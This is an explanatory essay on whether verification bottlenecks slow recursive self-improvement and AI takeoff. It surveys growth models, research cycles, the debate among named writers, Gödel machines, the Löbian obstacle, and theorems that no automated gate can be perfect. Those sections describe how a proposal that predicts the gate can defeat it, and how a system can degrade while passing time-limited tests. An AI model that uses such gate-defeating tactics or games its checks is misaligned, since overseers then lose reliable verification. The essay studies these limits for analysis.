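# Verification bottlenecks in arguments about recursive self-improvement and takeoff speed

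## Recursive self-improvement, takeoff speed and verification

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the next round of research. Some researchers think this process could take AI from roughly human research ability to far beyond it within months. Others expect that to take many years, or expect progress to level off early. One argument for the slower view is based on verification, which here means finding out, by any method, whether a proposed change, result or successor system is as good as it appears. A system that designs its successor will produce many proposals, and something has to tell the good ones from the bad. If that work is slow, research runs into a verification bottleneck, where the rate of checking sets the speed of research and more or better proposals add little.

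### Good's argument and takeoff speed

The idea of an AI that builds better AI predates modern AI methods. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

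Self-improvement is recursive when each system builds the next. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, spells out the step that Good left implicit: a first system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better at AI research because it is better at intellectual work generally. Errors can also pass from one system to the next. If the first system accepts a change without noticing that it damages the second, the damaged system then designs the third.

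Writers use the term "recursive self-improvement" differently. Ord applies it even where people still do almost all of the work, and even where the gains soon taper off. The *Technical primer* published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2026 uses it for full automation, with no human intervention. The difference matters for verification because people may still do all of the judging in a partly automated process.

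Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. It is separate from when takeoff begins, so a late takeoff could still be fast. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 with researchers from AI companies, government and academia. Participants with strong views tended to fall into two camps, one expecting rapid progress to highly automated research and very advanced systems, the other expecting slower progress and a much earlier plateau. Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the disagreement, because the camps start from different assumptions about how AI research works. How much of that research is hard to check is an assumption of this kind.

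Much of the debate concerns a software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms, data and training methods accelerate AI progress while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. A very fast takeoff seems most plausible through software because chip factories take years to build, whereas a better training method can be used as soon as someone has written and tested it.

Ord sets out a simple model of this case, which recent writers have adapted from the economics of growth. Let $A$ be the efficiency of AI systems, meaning how much research labour they supply per unit of computing power, and let $C$ be the computing power available. Total research labour is then $L = CA$. Labour raises efficiency, but with two kinds of drag. Researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts, so doubling their number less than doubles the output; an exponent $\lambda$, at most 1, captures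 this. And ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, which a second number, $\beta$, captures. With $\delta$ for the productivity of each researcher, the rate of improvement is

$$\dot{A} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}.$$

When $C$ is fixed, successive doublings of efficiency get faster if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$ and slower if it is smaller. If, for illustration, $\lambda = 0.75$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the exponent on $A$ is 1.25 and each doubling takes about 16% less time than the one before. If the values are swapped, the exponent is 0.75 and each doubling takes about 19% longer. In the first case, efficiency in the model reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this would literally happen; the model would stop fitting before then, though possibly after an enormous rise.

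The equation has no term for verification. The effort of checking is absorbed into the constants, and the model treats it as one more kind of labour that speeds up as $A$ grows. Ord also considers the generation time, the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop. He shows that, however large the gain from each loop, growth cannot become infinite at a finite date unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Every loop includes some checking, so the time spent checking is part of the generation time.

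### One cycle of AI research

There is no standard description of one trip around the loop. Toner and colleagues divide the work between research scientists, who form hypotheses, design experiments and choose among ideas, and research engineers, who write the code, monitor the experiments and fix bugs. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a proposal from a research group that tracks AI progress, lists more than sixty tasks under six headings, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. A coarser list is enough here. Suppose a team at an AI company wants to train its next language model with less computing power.

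1. Choose a problem. The team settles on the optimizer, the rule by which training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). No test has shown that this is the right place to look. The team has judged that it is.
2. Propose a change. Somebody suggests a new rule. Colleagues have seen many such suggestions and discard most of them after a short conversation, which is already a form of verification, if a fallible one.
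3. Implement it. An engineer or an AI agent writes the code, and tests check that the program computes the rule on the whiteboard and not some other rule.
4. Test it. The team trains small models with the old rule and the new one and compares them.
5. Decide whether to keep it. The new rule seems to help a little. Does the gain justify the extra complexity, and will it survive in a model a thousand times larger?
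6. Build on it. The rule goes into the main training run along with dozens of other changes, and later work takes it for granted. A fault that the small tests missed may come to light here, weeks afterwards, tangled up with the effects of everything else.

Every step includes some checking, but only the checks at the third and fourth steps follow a set procedure. Those at the first, second and fifth depend largely on judgment. At the sixth, how well the larger model turns out is an unplanned check.

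The steps also depend on one another. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which describes how the company's researchers use AI agents, lists writing evaluations and catching bugs and unsafe behaviour during training among the necessary parts of the process. It warns that a failure at any one part can hold up the entire loop. Small loops also run inside large ones. A team may repeat steps two to five many times in a week. The loop that matters most for Ord's generation time produces a new generation of models, and it runs far less often.

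### Three things that "verification" can mean

The optimizer example involves three different kinds of checking, and confusing them leads to errors in arguments about takeoff.

The narrowest is checking that code or a proof is correct. Training works by computing, for each weight, how fast the model's error would change if that weight changed. A programmer who has derived a formula for this slope can check the code by brute force: move one weight $w$ up by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, then down by the same amount, measure the error $E$ both times, and work out

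$$\frac{E(w+\varepsilon) - E(w-\varepsilon)}{2\varepsilon}.$$

If the result agrees with the code's answer to several digits for a good sample of weights, the code is almost certainly right. This check takes seconds on a small model and requires no human judgment. Similarly, programs called proof checkers accept a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the stated rules. However, checking that an optimizer is implemented correctly doesn't show whether it is useful.

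To test whether a new training rule improves a model, a team trains one model with the old rule and one with the new, using the same data and computing power, and measures how well each predicts text that it did not see in training. Because training starts from random weights, two runs with the same rule will also differ. Suppose that the standard deviation between such runs is 0.02 on the error scale, and that the new rule appears to lower the error by 0.02. One run of each rule is too few to tell whether the improvement is real. It takes about eight runs of each before the difference is twice its standard error, and a gain half as large would take thirty-two. Even then, the team has tested only small models on one measure, and the result might not hold for larger models or other measures.

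In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time and at best achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. They could measure improvement, so the shortfall probably lay in the ideas they tried or in their choice among them. These results are early, though, and cover only one target technique.

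The third kind of checking is judging whether a line of research is worth pursuing, which has to happen before any decisive test exists. This ability is usually called research judgment or research taste. Epoch AI gives the example of deciding whether to scale up a recipe for post-training, the stage in which developers turn a model that has learned to predict text into a useful assistant or agent. The recipe has done well on a small model, which is relevant evidence but doesn't settle whether it will work at full scale. A full-scale trial would occupy many chips for weeks, and other teams want those chips, so the team must decide whether the trial is worth running before it can see the result. Mistakes are also hard to learn from. The team will eventually find out if it backs a bad recipe, but if it drops a good one, there may never be an experiment that shows the error.

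Passing or failing one kind of verification does not settle the others. A first attempt at a promising idea often makes the model worse, and a change that raises a score may lead nowhere. A claim that AI research is easy or hard to verify should therefore specify the kind of verification. The claim that it is easy is mostly right for the first kind but very much in dispute for the third.

### The generation–verification gap

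Checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Suppose someone wants two whole numbers larger than 1 whose product is 8,051. Dividing by each prime in turn (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) succeeds on the twenty-third attempt, with 83. Checking the answer, 83 times 97, takes one multiplication. The gap grows quickly with the size of the numbers. Doubling the number of digits roughly squares the number of steps trial division needs in the worst case, while long multiplication takes only about four times the work.

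The generation–verification gap is the amount by which a system is better at recognizing good outputs than at producing them. It matters for self-improvement because a system can use its ability to recognize good outputs to get better at producing them. For example, a model that solves a certain kind of problem in 1% of its attempts, but always recognizes a correct solution, will find one about 63% of the time if it gets a hundred attempts. Its developers can then train it on the solutions it found, so that it succeeds more often on the first attempt. A model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones gains nothing from the extra attempts, since it has to choose among its answers blindly.

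The gap between how well a system can check answers and how well it can produce them depends on the system and the task, and factoring is an unusually favorable case. Checking proposed factors is quick and conclusive, no matter who found them. A researcher can write out a proposal for the post-training recipe in an afternoon, but only a full-scale trial can check it conclusively. Without that trial, a system asked to judge the proposal may be barely better at recognizing good recipes than at inventing them. In that case the gap is small, and a system that samples a hundred recipes has no good way to choose among them.

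### Who does the checking in late 2026

AI agents now work on most of the cycle. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an estimate by the evaluator METR that capabilities at the AI company Anthropic are advancing roughly twice as fast as before. AISI describes agents that write and run code, repair research infrastructure, carry out experiments and, in some projects, propose and test their own ideas. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organization were doing 3.1 workdays of work for each workday of human labour. Their skill is uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports from OpenAI's November figures that agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, and that they do well at checking on training runs but fail at three quarters of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished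 models. OpenAI also found that over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, although this count comes from an AI classifier and covers only tasks whose outcome it could establish. High-level planning remains a minimal share of what the agents write. According to AISI, people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, so the first and fifth steps of the cycle are still done mainly by humans.

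## The argument, premise by premise

According to the verification argument, takeoff can't be fast until automatic checks or AI systems can take over the judging that people still do, and that will take a long time. The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. In each cycle of self-improvement, the current generation of AI systems must reliably judge the outputs of the next.
2. Weak judging sharply lowers the gain from each cycle.
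3. A large share of AI research is hard to check.
4. Experiments and metrics cannot fill the gap.
5. AI judgment will not improve fast enough to fill it either.

Conclusion: checking sets the pace of self-improvement, so takeoff is slow.

Writers usually defend two or three of these premises and leave the others unstated, but all five have to hold. If each had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about 33%. Premises 4 and 5 are probably not independent, though, because an AI system learns judgment from feedback, and it gets little feedback where no experiment or metric can show whether a decision was good.

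### Why each cycle needs a judge

The economist Catalini, in *Where Self-Improving AI is the Beginning of Infinity*, gives a reason for the first two premises. Ideas compound only if later work can rely on earlier work, so someone or something has to confirm a new idea before others build on it. He compares ambitious ideas to lottery tickets. Most are worthless and a few are very valuable, but to an owner who can't tell them apart, each is worth only the average. Suppose one proposed change in a thousand would raise a model's score by 500 points and each of the others would lower it by 1. A lab that can recognize the good change gains 500 points, while a lab that picks a change at random loses about half a point on average, however many proposals it has.

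Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) find a similar pattern in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers. They argue that every self-improvement loop rests on a claim that some signal, such as a test or another model's verdict, can replace human judgment, and that the quality of that signal limits how far the loop can go. In one experiment they describe, models from three providers criticized and revised their own work for ten rounds. Without any outside check, the amount of new information in each round fell by 55% and the revisions turned into rewording. A single verification step in the third round restored progress. However, ten rounds of revision are very different from ten generations of models, and Chen and colleagues call the link between good verifiers and strong self-improvement a qualitative pattern, not a measured law.

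Premise 1 refers to each generation because a judge can go out of date. As *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out, constraints that hold for one version of a system, or of its evaluator, may fail after a revision. An AI reviewer that catches the typical mistakes of today's coding agents may miss those of a more capable successor. A lab therefore can't validate its reviewer once and rely on it indefinitely.

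### Is AI research hard to check?

Most of the disagreement is about premise 3. In *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose a "law" that verification, not capability, sets the frontier of self-improvement, which seems to support the verification argument. They counted 55 closed improvement loops across 22 domains and graded each domain by how people check its practical work, from tests a computer can run (grade 1) to expert opinion with no correct answer to compare it with (grade 5). Domains that were harder to check had fewer loops (rank correlation −0.75), and 53 of the 55 loops were in grades 1 to 3.

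This could be because models are more capable in the domains that are easy to check. Tan and colleagues had capability scores for seventeen of the domains. After they controlled for capability, the correlation between grade and number of loops was still −0.67. After they controlled for grade, the correlation between capability and number of loops fell to 0.45, which was not statistically significant. With so few domains, these figures are stronger evidence that checking matters than that capability doesn't.

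The law also concerns where loops exist, not how fast they run. AI research isn't at the hard end of the scale. Tan and colleagues put replication of machine-learning results in grade 3, among the domains where loops have closed. But replication has a known result to aim at, which new research lacks, so their data don't settle premise 3.

Catalini accepts the first two premises but rejects premise 3 for AI research. In his view, how hard it is to check a result depends on the domain. A computer can check a proof or a program almost at once, while it may take years to learn whether a business strategy works, and he expects self-improvement to stall in such slow domains. But he calls AI research "instantly benchmarked, self-grading" and expects very fast progress there. He offers little support for this description, which fits coding and testing a new training rule better than choosing the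 problem or deciding whether to scale the rule up.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) rejects premise 3 at greater length. He describes how AI has become extremely good at well-defined mathematical problems. In autumn 2026, it solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours, but without showing that it could ask deep new questions. Patel thinks this limitation matters less in AI research than in mathematics, because mathematicians want to understand their subject, whereas AI companies mainly want to know whether a recipe produces better models. Working through a long list of small conjectures would therefore be more valuable to an AI company than to mathematics.

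Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, disputes that inference. Developers train current models on tasks with automatically checkable answers, so progress on those tasks doesn't show progress on the rest of research. He cites a study from summer 2026 that gave agents the research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and had the papers' human researchers grade the results. The agents could do the engineering but failed at choosing hypotheses, deciding what evidence would settle a question and recognizing when to start over. The study is good evidence that AI research includes hard-to-check work and that the agents were bad at it. It doesn't show that fast progress requires that work, and Patel's example from mathematics counts against Salvaggio on that point.

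Nathan Lambert, who works on training language models, gave an older defence of premise 3 in his April 2025 Interconnects essay *State of play of AI progress*. He granted that some goals, such as lowering a model's prediction error, are easy to check, but argued that these no longer held training back. His example is Tülu 3, a model he worked on. The team added a small dataset to teach the model to follow instructions, and found that it also improved the model's mathematics and reasoning. Lambert calls this a lucky find that no one could have reached by steadily improving a score. But the team could measure the benefit once it had appeared, and only lacked a way of knowing beforehand where to look, so the example is mainly about research judgment.

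### Can anything replace human judgment?

Patel and one of his critics, Cindy Wu, disagree about premise 4. Wu objected that people have to define a metric before an AI system can improve it, and that defining one the system can't game takes most of the effort. Patel (2026) replies in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that good metrics already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game or how many open mathematical problems it solves. He adds that better learning methods tend to help across many tasks. For example, researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, but it also works for general text and images. Patel thus rejects premise 4 as well as premise 3, but his case depends on these scores remaining meaningful when a lab optimizes hard for them,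 which Wu doubts.

Premise 5 is a forecast, and there is some evidence against it. Chen and colleagues found that in 2026 at least five separate lines of work arrived at the idea of improving the judge along with the system it judges. They also describe an AI system that ran the post-training of a mid-sized model for several weeks without human involvement. Partway through, the system detected that its internal score kept reaching new highs while its results on an external target did not improve, and it began to treat a high internal score as a warning sign. Chen and colleagues see this as the first real-world hint that a loop can escape a corrupted signal. However, the system could compare its score with an external target, which may not exist in hard-to-check research.

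Better judging might also not be enough. Chen and colleagues divide setting research directions into two tasks. The first is evaluating a proposed direction, which is a form of verification. The second is deciding which questions to consider and noticing when a question is no longer worth asking. A perfect judge of proposals would still need someone to propose the right ones. If AI systems are also poor at the second task, research could be slow for a reason that the five premises leave out.

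### How slow is "slow"?

The conclusion can be that self-improvement stalls, that it continues slowly, or that it runs only as fast as people can review. Each conclusion needs different support from the premises.

Self-improvement stalls only if weak judging wipes out the whole gain from each cycle, so that the mistakes a system accepts cancel its improvements. Premise 3 must also cover work that progress can't do without, and premises 4 and 5 must hold indefinitely, because a good enough experiment or AI judge would end the stall. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that, in the most general setting, no procedure that always reaches a decision can guarantee both that it accepts only improvements and that it never misses an available one. The proof uses a proposed change whose behaviour depends on whether the procedure accepts it. Self-improvement requires much less than this guarantee,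 since a lab that misses some improvements can still make others. The paper also shows that exhaustive checking works, relative to a limited test, when there is a known finite number of proposals.

The claim that self-improvement continues, but slowly, requires weaker assumptions. Weak judging has to remove a large part of the gain from each cycle, and the substitutes for judgment have to arrive late or take a lot of time. Even in a fully automated lab, experiments that each took a month could set the pace. Ord's result on generation time implies that such a lab could not reach infinite growth in finite time. Its growth could still be very fast, so slow checking doesn't by itself establish a slow takeoff.

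The conclusion that self-improvement can run only as fast as people can review depends mainly on premise 5, that AI judges will remain worse than human reviewers at the decisions that matter. Suppose a team can review twenty proposals a week and its agents go from producing twenty a week to two thousand. The extra proposals add little unless an AI system has the judgment to pick out the best twenty. Premise 2 also matters because it explains why the company keeps its reviewers. If weak judging did little harm, a company in a race could let AI systems decide and accept the errors. A law requiring human approval would also limit the pace to human review, even if premises 3 to 5 were false, but that limit would be a policy choice that people could reverse.

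### Lambert and Naam on other frictions

Some well-known sceptics of fast takeoff base their case only partly on verification, or not on it at all. Lambert returned to the subject in his 2026 Interconnects essay *Lossy self-improvement*. He writes that an intelligence explosion requires models to keep producing better models, the gains to grow with each model, and the loop not to lose efficiency. He expects friction to undermine all three conditions, and progress to look more linear than exponential.

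The friction closest to the verification argument is that AI can automate too narrow a range of research. Agents do well at lowering a single metric, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together and balance many metrics at once. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty of good post-training lies in gaining the last 1 to 3% of performance without damaging the model's other abilities.

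He also expects diminishing returns from running more agents in parallel. Agents built on similar models tend to have similar ideas, and few people could think of useful work for 300 agents every day. Verification plays some part in this, because he expects the final limits to be the intuition of a few top researchers and the time it takes to run experiments. Companies also have limited computing power, and their leaders decide which projects get it, a political friction that easier checking would not remove.

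The futurist Ramez Naam's argument relies on verification even less. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the self-improvement loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, by the economics writer Smith (2026), summarizes Naam's reasons: AI can automate only short pieces of the research process, each increase in capability brings a smaller speedup, and faster progress needs exponentially more computing power and money. Naam also saw no sign of acceleration, but he was writing in September, before METR published its estimate of the speedup at Anthropic and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it. His points about diminishing returns and resources don't depend on whether progress has accelerated, and they would still apply if checking were effortless and perfect.

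### Scarce compute, scarce data and harder ideas

Critics have long doubted a fast takeoff for several reasons. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) cites critics from 2015 onwards and lists the difficulty of evaluation separately from diminishing returns. If an oracle could tell a lab, instantly and for free, whether any proposed change would help, the verification bottleneck would disappear, but other obstacles, such as diminishing returns, might remain.

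Computing power is one constraint. AI researchers need chips to run experiments and train models, so extra research labour may achieve little without more chips. The oracle would help considerably, because many experiments check ideas, but the lab would still need chips to train its models. Conversely, a hundred times as many chips would not settle a question that no experiment can answer. The two constraints overlap where checking is possible but takes a lot of computing power. Catalini notes that sufficiently realistic simulations could replace slow real-world checks, in which case verification would depend on computing power.

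The evidence is mixed on whether research labour can substitute for computing power. Chen and colleagues report a study by Whitfill and Wu that fitted two models to data from four leading labs from 2014 to 2024. Labour can substitute for computing power in one model, but not in the other, which accounts for the scale of the largest training runs. In that second model, the shortage of chips slows progress.

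Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance organization GovAI, makes the argument from scarce data in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. He argues that much of the knowledge behind AI research exists only in people's heads or depends on studies that no one has run, which limits what AI systems can learn. He suspects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, collecting enough data would take months and the first attempt to use it would fail. Tom Davidson of the research organization Forethought expects that AI systems will soon be able to learn from much less data, which would weaken this argument.

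The oracle would provide some of the missing data, since a system could train on its verdicts about research ideas. It would not provide the practical knowledge of how to run a chip factory. Scarce data may also be one reason for premise 5, because AI systems may be slow to acquire good research judgment if there are few records of it.

Finally, good ideas may become harder to find. The oracle would identify the good ideas that remained, but it wouldn't make them more common or more valuable. Forecasters disagree about how much this matters. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that the feedback from better AI researchers probably outweighs diminishing returns. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Smith summarizes, conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

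This last argument is the easiest to confuse with the verification argument, because both predict that each unit of progress will take more research. That increase doesn't show whether good ideas have become rarer or harder to recognize. The two problems can also make each other worse. Once researchers have found the large improvements, they have to look for smaller ones, which take many more training runs to distinguish from chance.

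## Must a system be able to prove that its successor is better?

According to premise 1, each generation of AI systems must reliably judge the outputs of the next. On the strictest reading, a system may adopt a change only when it is certain that the change is an improvement. If self-improvement required that, the verification argument would be very strong, because results from logic and computer science show that such certainty is unattainable in most cases. Those results are correct, but it is doubtful that self-improvement requires certainty.

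### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that decides on rewrites, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with two components. One interacts with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program. The other searches for proofs, using axioms that describe the computer's hardware, the program's initial code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function, which gives the expected reward over the rest of the machine's lifetime.

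The searcher generates candidate rewrites together with attempted proofs, and looks for a theorem of the form

$$u(\text{switch to the rewrite now}) > u(\text{keep the current code}).$$

A Gödel machine rewrites its code when it proves that doing so has higher expected utility than keeping the current code. Keeping the current code includes continuing to search, so its expected utility already counts any better rewrite that the machine might find later. The proof therefore shows that waiting isn't worthwhile. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal, given the axioms and assuming that they are consistent.

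Some rewrites would be easy to justify. Schmidhuber's example is a change that doubles the speed of one of the proof searcher's subroutines. The machine only has to show that the time saved is worth more than the time spent switching, without calculating the exact utility of the change.

The new optimizer from the earlier example is a much harder case. It is useful if it lowers a language model's error on human-written text, and nobody has axioms that would imply this. Such axioms would have to describe the text and how training on it changes a network with billions of weights. Schmidhuber answers a similar worry by adding the axioms of probability, so that the machine can prove statements about expected reward. This deals with uncertain outcomes, but the machine still needs a description of its environment. The description can be very broad, covering every environment that a computer could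 generate, for example. But the less it rules out, the fewer rewrites the machine can prove useful.

The search is also extremely slow. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries every program that might generate a proof, giving longer programs a smaller share of the running time. If there are 64 possible instructions, a particular program of 20 instructions gets about one part in $10^{36}$ of the time. A computer performing $10^{18}$ steps per second could take about 40 billion years to run one step of it. The design allows any initial searcher, and an AI system that is good at mathematics would search far more cleverly. The missing axioms are the bigger problem, because no searcher can prove what doesn't follow from the axioms it has.

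Schmidhuber also acknowledges that, even with unlimited computing power, the machine would have to ignore improvements whose benefit it could not prove. This follows from Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic, and whose axioms a computer can list, leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber thinks this should not worry anyone, because where no proof exists "humans cannot do much either". But the history of machine learning suggests that humans can find improvements without proof. For example, researchers adopted the transformer because it did well in experiments, without a proof that it would.

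### Why a proof-based agent can't trust its equal

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) asked whether an agent that acts only on proofs could approve a successor of the same kind, which could then approve its own successor, and so on indefinitely. They called such agents "tiling" because the same design repeats in each generation.

A system checking a smarter successor has to reason about it in general terms, because it cannot work out what the successor would do in every situation. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) explain in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that if the parent could work out all of its successor's choices, the successor would not be smarter. They call this more general reasoning Vingean reflection, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

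People can sometimes judge what a system will try to achieve without being able to predict its actions. The programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not predict its moves. But the LessWrong article *Vingean reflection* points out that they understood how it searched through possible games, so they had good reason to believe it would play to win.

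A proof-based agent must prove a general statement, such as "whatever action the successor takes, it will be acceptable". Löb's theorem (1955) is an obstacle to such a proof. It says that if a proof system that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove "if $X$ is provable in this system, then $X$ is true", it can prove $X$. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) concludes that a proof system can show its own proofs of a statement to be reliable only when it can already prove the statement.

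The proof of the theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let $S$ be the sentence "if this system can prove $S$, then $X$ is true". Suppose the system could prove $S$. It could then also prove that it had done so, because checking a proof is mechanical, and the two together would give a proof of $X$. The system can follow this reasoning itself, so it can prove "if $S$ is provable, then $X$ is provable". If it can also prove "if $X$ is provable, then $X$ is true", then it can prove "if $S$ is provable, then $X$ is true", which is $S$. The system can therefore prove $S$ and, by the earlier reasoning, $X$.

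For an agent that is considering a successor, the argument runs as follows:

1. The parent acts only on what it can prove in a system $T$, and the successor would do the same.
2. The parent can't list the successor's future actions, so it must show that any action the successor takes will be acceptable.
3. It can show that the successor will act only after proving in $T$ that the action is acceptable.
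4. To conclude that the action really is acceptable, the parent must prove in $T$ that whenever $T$ proves an action acceptable, the action is acceptable.
5. By Löb's theorem, $T$ can prove this about an action only if it can already prove that the action is acceptable. If $T$ could prove it about every action, it would also prove that every harmful action was acceptable.
6. The parent therefore can't approve the successor by this route, even if the successor's reasoning is exactly as sound as its own.

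The parent can still approve a successor that uses a weaker proof system. For example, a stack of systems can start with ordinary arithmetic, with each later system adding the assumption that everything provable in the one below it is true. An agent that uses the hundredth system can then approve a successor that uses the ninety-ninth. But it is hard to call this self-improvement, because each generation can prove less than its parent, and the stack runs out after a hundred generations.

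The obstacle affects the Gödel machine too, even in Schmidhuber's easy example. After the machine speeds up its proof searcher, it will act on theorems that the new searcher finds. The obvious way to prove that the change is useful requires assuming that those theorems will be true.

### How much the obstacle matters

In the abstract of their paper, reproduced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares describe proof-based agents as the best available model of abstract reasoning about successors, but say that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs. Both worked at MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares and Fallenstein add that many of the same difficulties reappear in early attempts to combine logic with probability.

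Others have found ways around it. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests restricting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite. The machine then only has to accept particular conclusions that its successor reaches, which is easier than verifying in advance everything the successor might do. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves, and proposes two replacements that avoid this.

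For takeoff, the most important reply is that an agent may not need proof. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents would tile, meaning that they would preserve their properties from one generation to the next. *Understanding Trust* sketches conditions under which agents that maximize expected utility would do so. A company that is 95% confident in a new model can also release it without proving anything about the model's future reasoning.

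Soares and Fallenstein wanted more confidence than this for safety reasons. They argue that if a system becomes superintelligent by modifying itself, its effect on the world depends entirely on whether its original reasoning about those modifications was correct. This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that a less cautious system or company would improve more slowly.

### No automatic gate is perfect

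Tests, trained reward models and AI reviewers accept or reject a change without proving that it is good. *The Self-Improvement Problem* treats them as "gates", programs that always finish and answer yes or no. As the previous section explained, the paper gives a short proof that no gate can be guaranteed to accept every available improvement and reject everything else.

Give a program a score of 1 if it eventually outputs 1 on a fixed input, and 0 otherwise. The current program outputs 0, so its score is 0. Now propose a replacement, $q$, that first runs the gate on itself and then does the opposite of what the verdict calls for:

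$$q \text{ outputs } \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the gate accepts } q,\\ 1 & \text{if the gate rejects } q. \end{cases}$$

If the gate accepts $q$, then $q$ is no better than the current program, but if the gate rejects $q$, then $q$ is an improvement. A standard theorem of computer science guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.

Several natural repairs also fail. Asking the gate only to find one improvement in a list of proposals, and giving it the code that generates the list, doesn't help because the list can include a program like $q$. Nor does letting the gate make random choices and requiring it to be right only two thirds of the time on each proposal, because a deterministic program could simulate all of those choices and take the likelier verdict, and that program would be a perfect gate. Keeping the gate's code secret makes $q$ harder to construct, but a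 proposal that defeats the gate still exists.

The result depends on three assumptions, and they fit real AI development to different degrees.

The first is that proposals can run for an unlimited time, which is never true in practice. If the gate stops each test after a fixed number of steps and considers a fixed number of proposals, exhaustive testing restores the guarantee for the time-limited score. The trick with $q$ no longer works, because testing the whole list takes longer than the limit for any one proposal, so a proposal that ran the gate inside itself would time out. But exhaustive testing can take a lot of computing. Twenty proposals with a one-hour test take 21 hours, including the test of the current system. If the proposals are post-training recipes that only a full-scale trial can test, the gate needs twenty full-scale trials.

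The second assumption is that a proposal's behaviour can depend on the gate's decision about it. A new version of a language model doesn't normally contain a copy of the tests that its developers will run, but a system that generates proposals can learn to predict the gate from past verdicts, a reviewer's comments or direct questions to the reviewer. The assumption fits automated research fairly well, since a system that proposes changes all day sees many verdicts. Its predictions would be imperfect, which makes mistakes by the gate more likely but not unavoidable, as they are under the perfect dependence in the proof.

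The third is that the guarantee must cover every possible program, which is where the theorem is furthest from practice. A gate that made one mistake in a million proposals would violate the guarantee but still be excellent. Similarly, engineers routinely prove that particular programs will stop, even though no program can decide this for every program.

A developer can also settle for a weaker guarantee than proof of improvement. A system that requires such proof before changing itself, as the Gödel machine does, never accepts a bad change if its axioms are true, but it misses infinitely many good ones. Amin argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that progress in software verification and language models makes it worth revisiting self-modifying systems that require a proof for each change. Such proofs could establish specific properties, such as that a modified agent still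 can't delete its own logs, which is much easier than proving that the agent has become a better researcher.

The theorem covers only procedures that a computer can carry out from start to finish, so it doesn't apply to gates that consult a person. This limit is no reason to think that people judge better than machines.

A second result in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, closer to what AI companies do, is that a system can get worse even though each update passes a time-limited test. Suppose a program can solve ten tasks, but too slowly for the time limit, so it scores 0. The first update makes it solve one task quickly but lose the ability to solve another. The score rises to 1, although the program can now solve only nine tasks. After five such updates, the score is 5, but the number of tasks the program can solve at any speed has fallen from ten to five. This can happen without self-reference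 or any attempt to fool the test. An occasional test with a longer time limit would expose the loss. The example is artificial, and the paper doesn't estimate how often anything like it happens in real systems.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine*, by Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues (2025), describes a self-improving system that replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with tests. The system consists of coding agents that edit their own code, such as their instructions, tools and workflow, while the language model inside each agent stays fixed.

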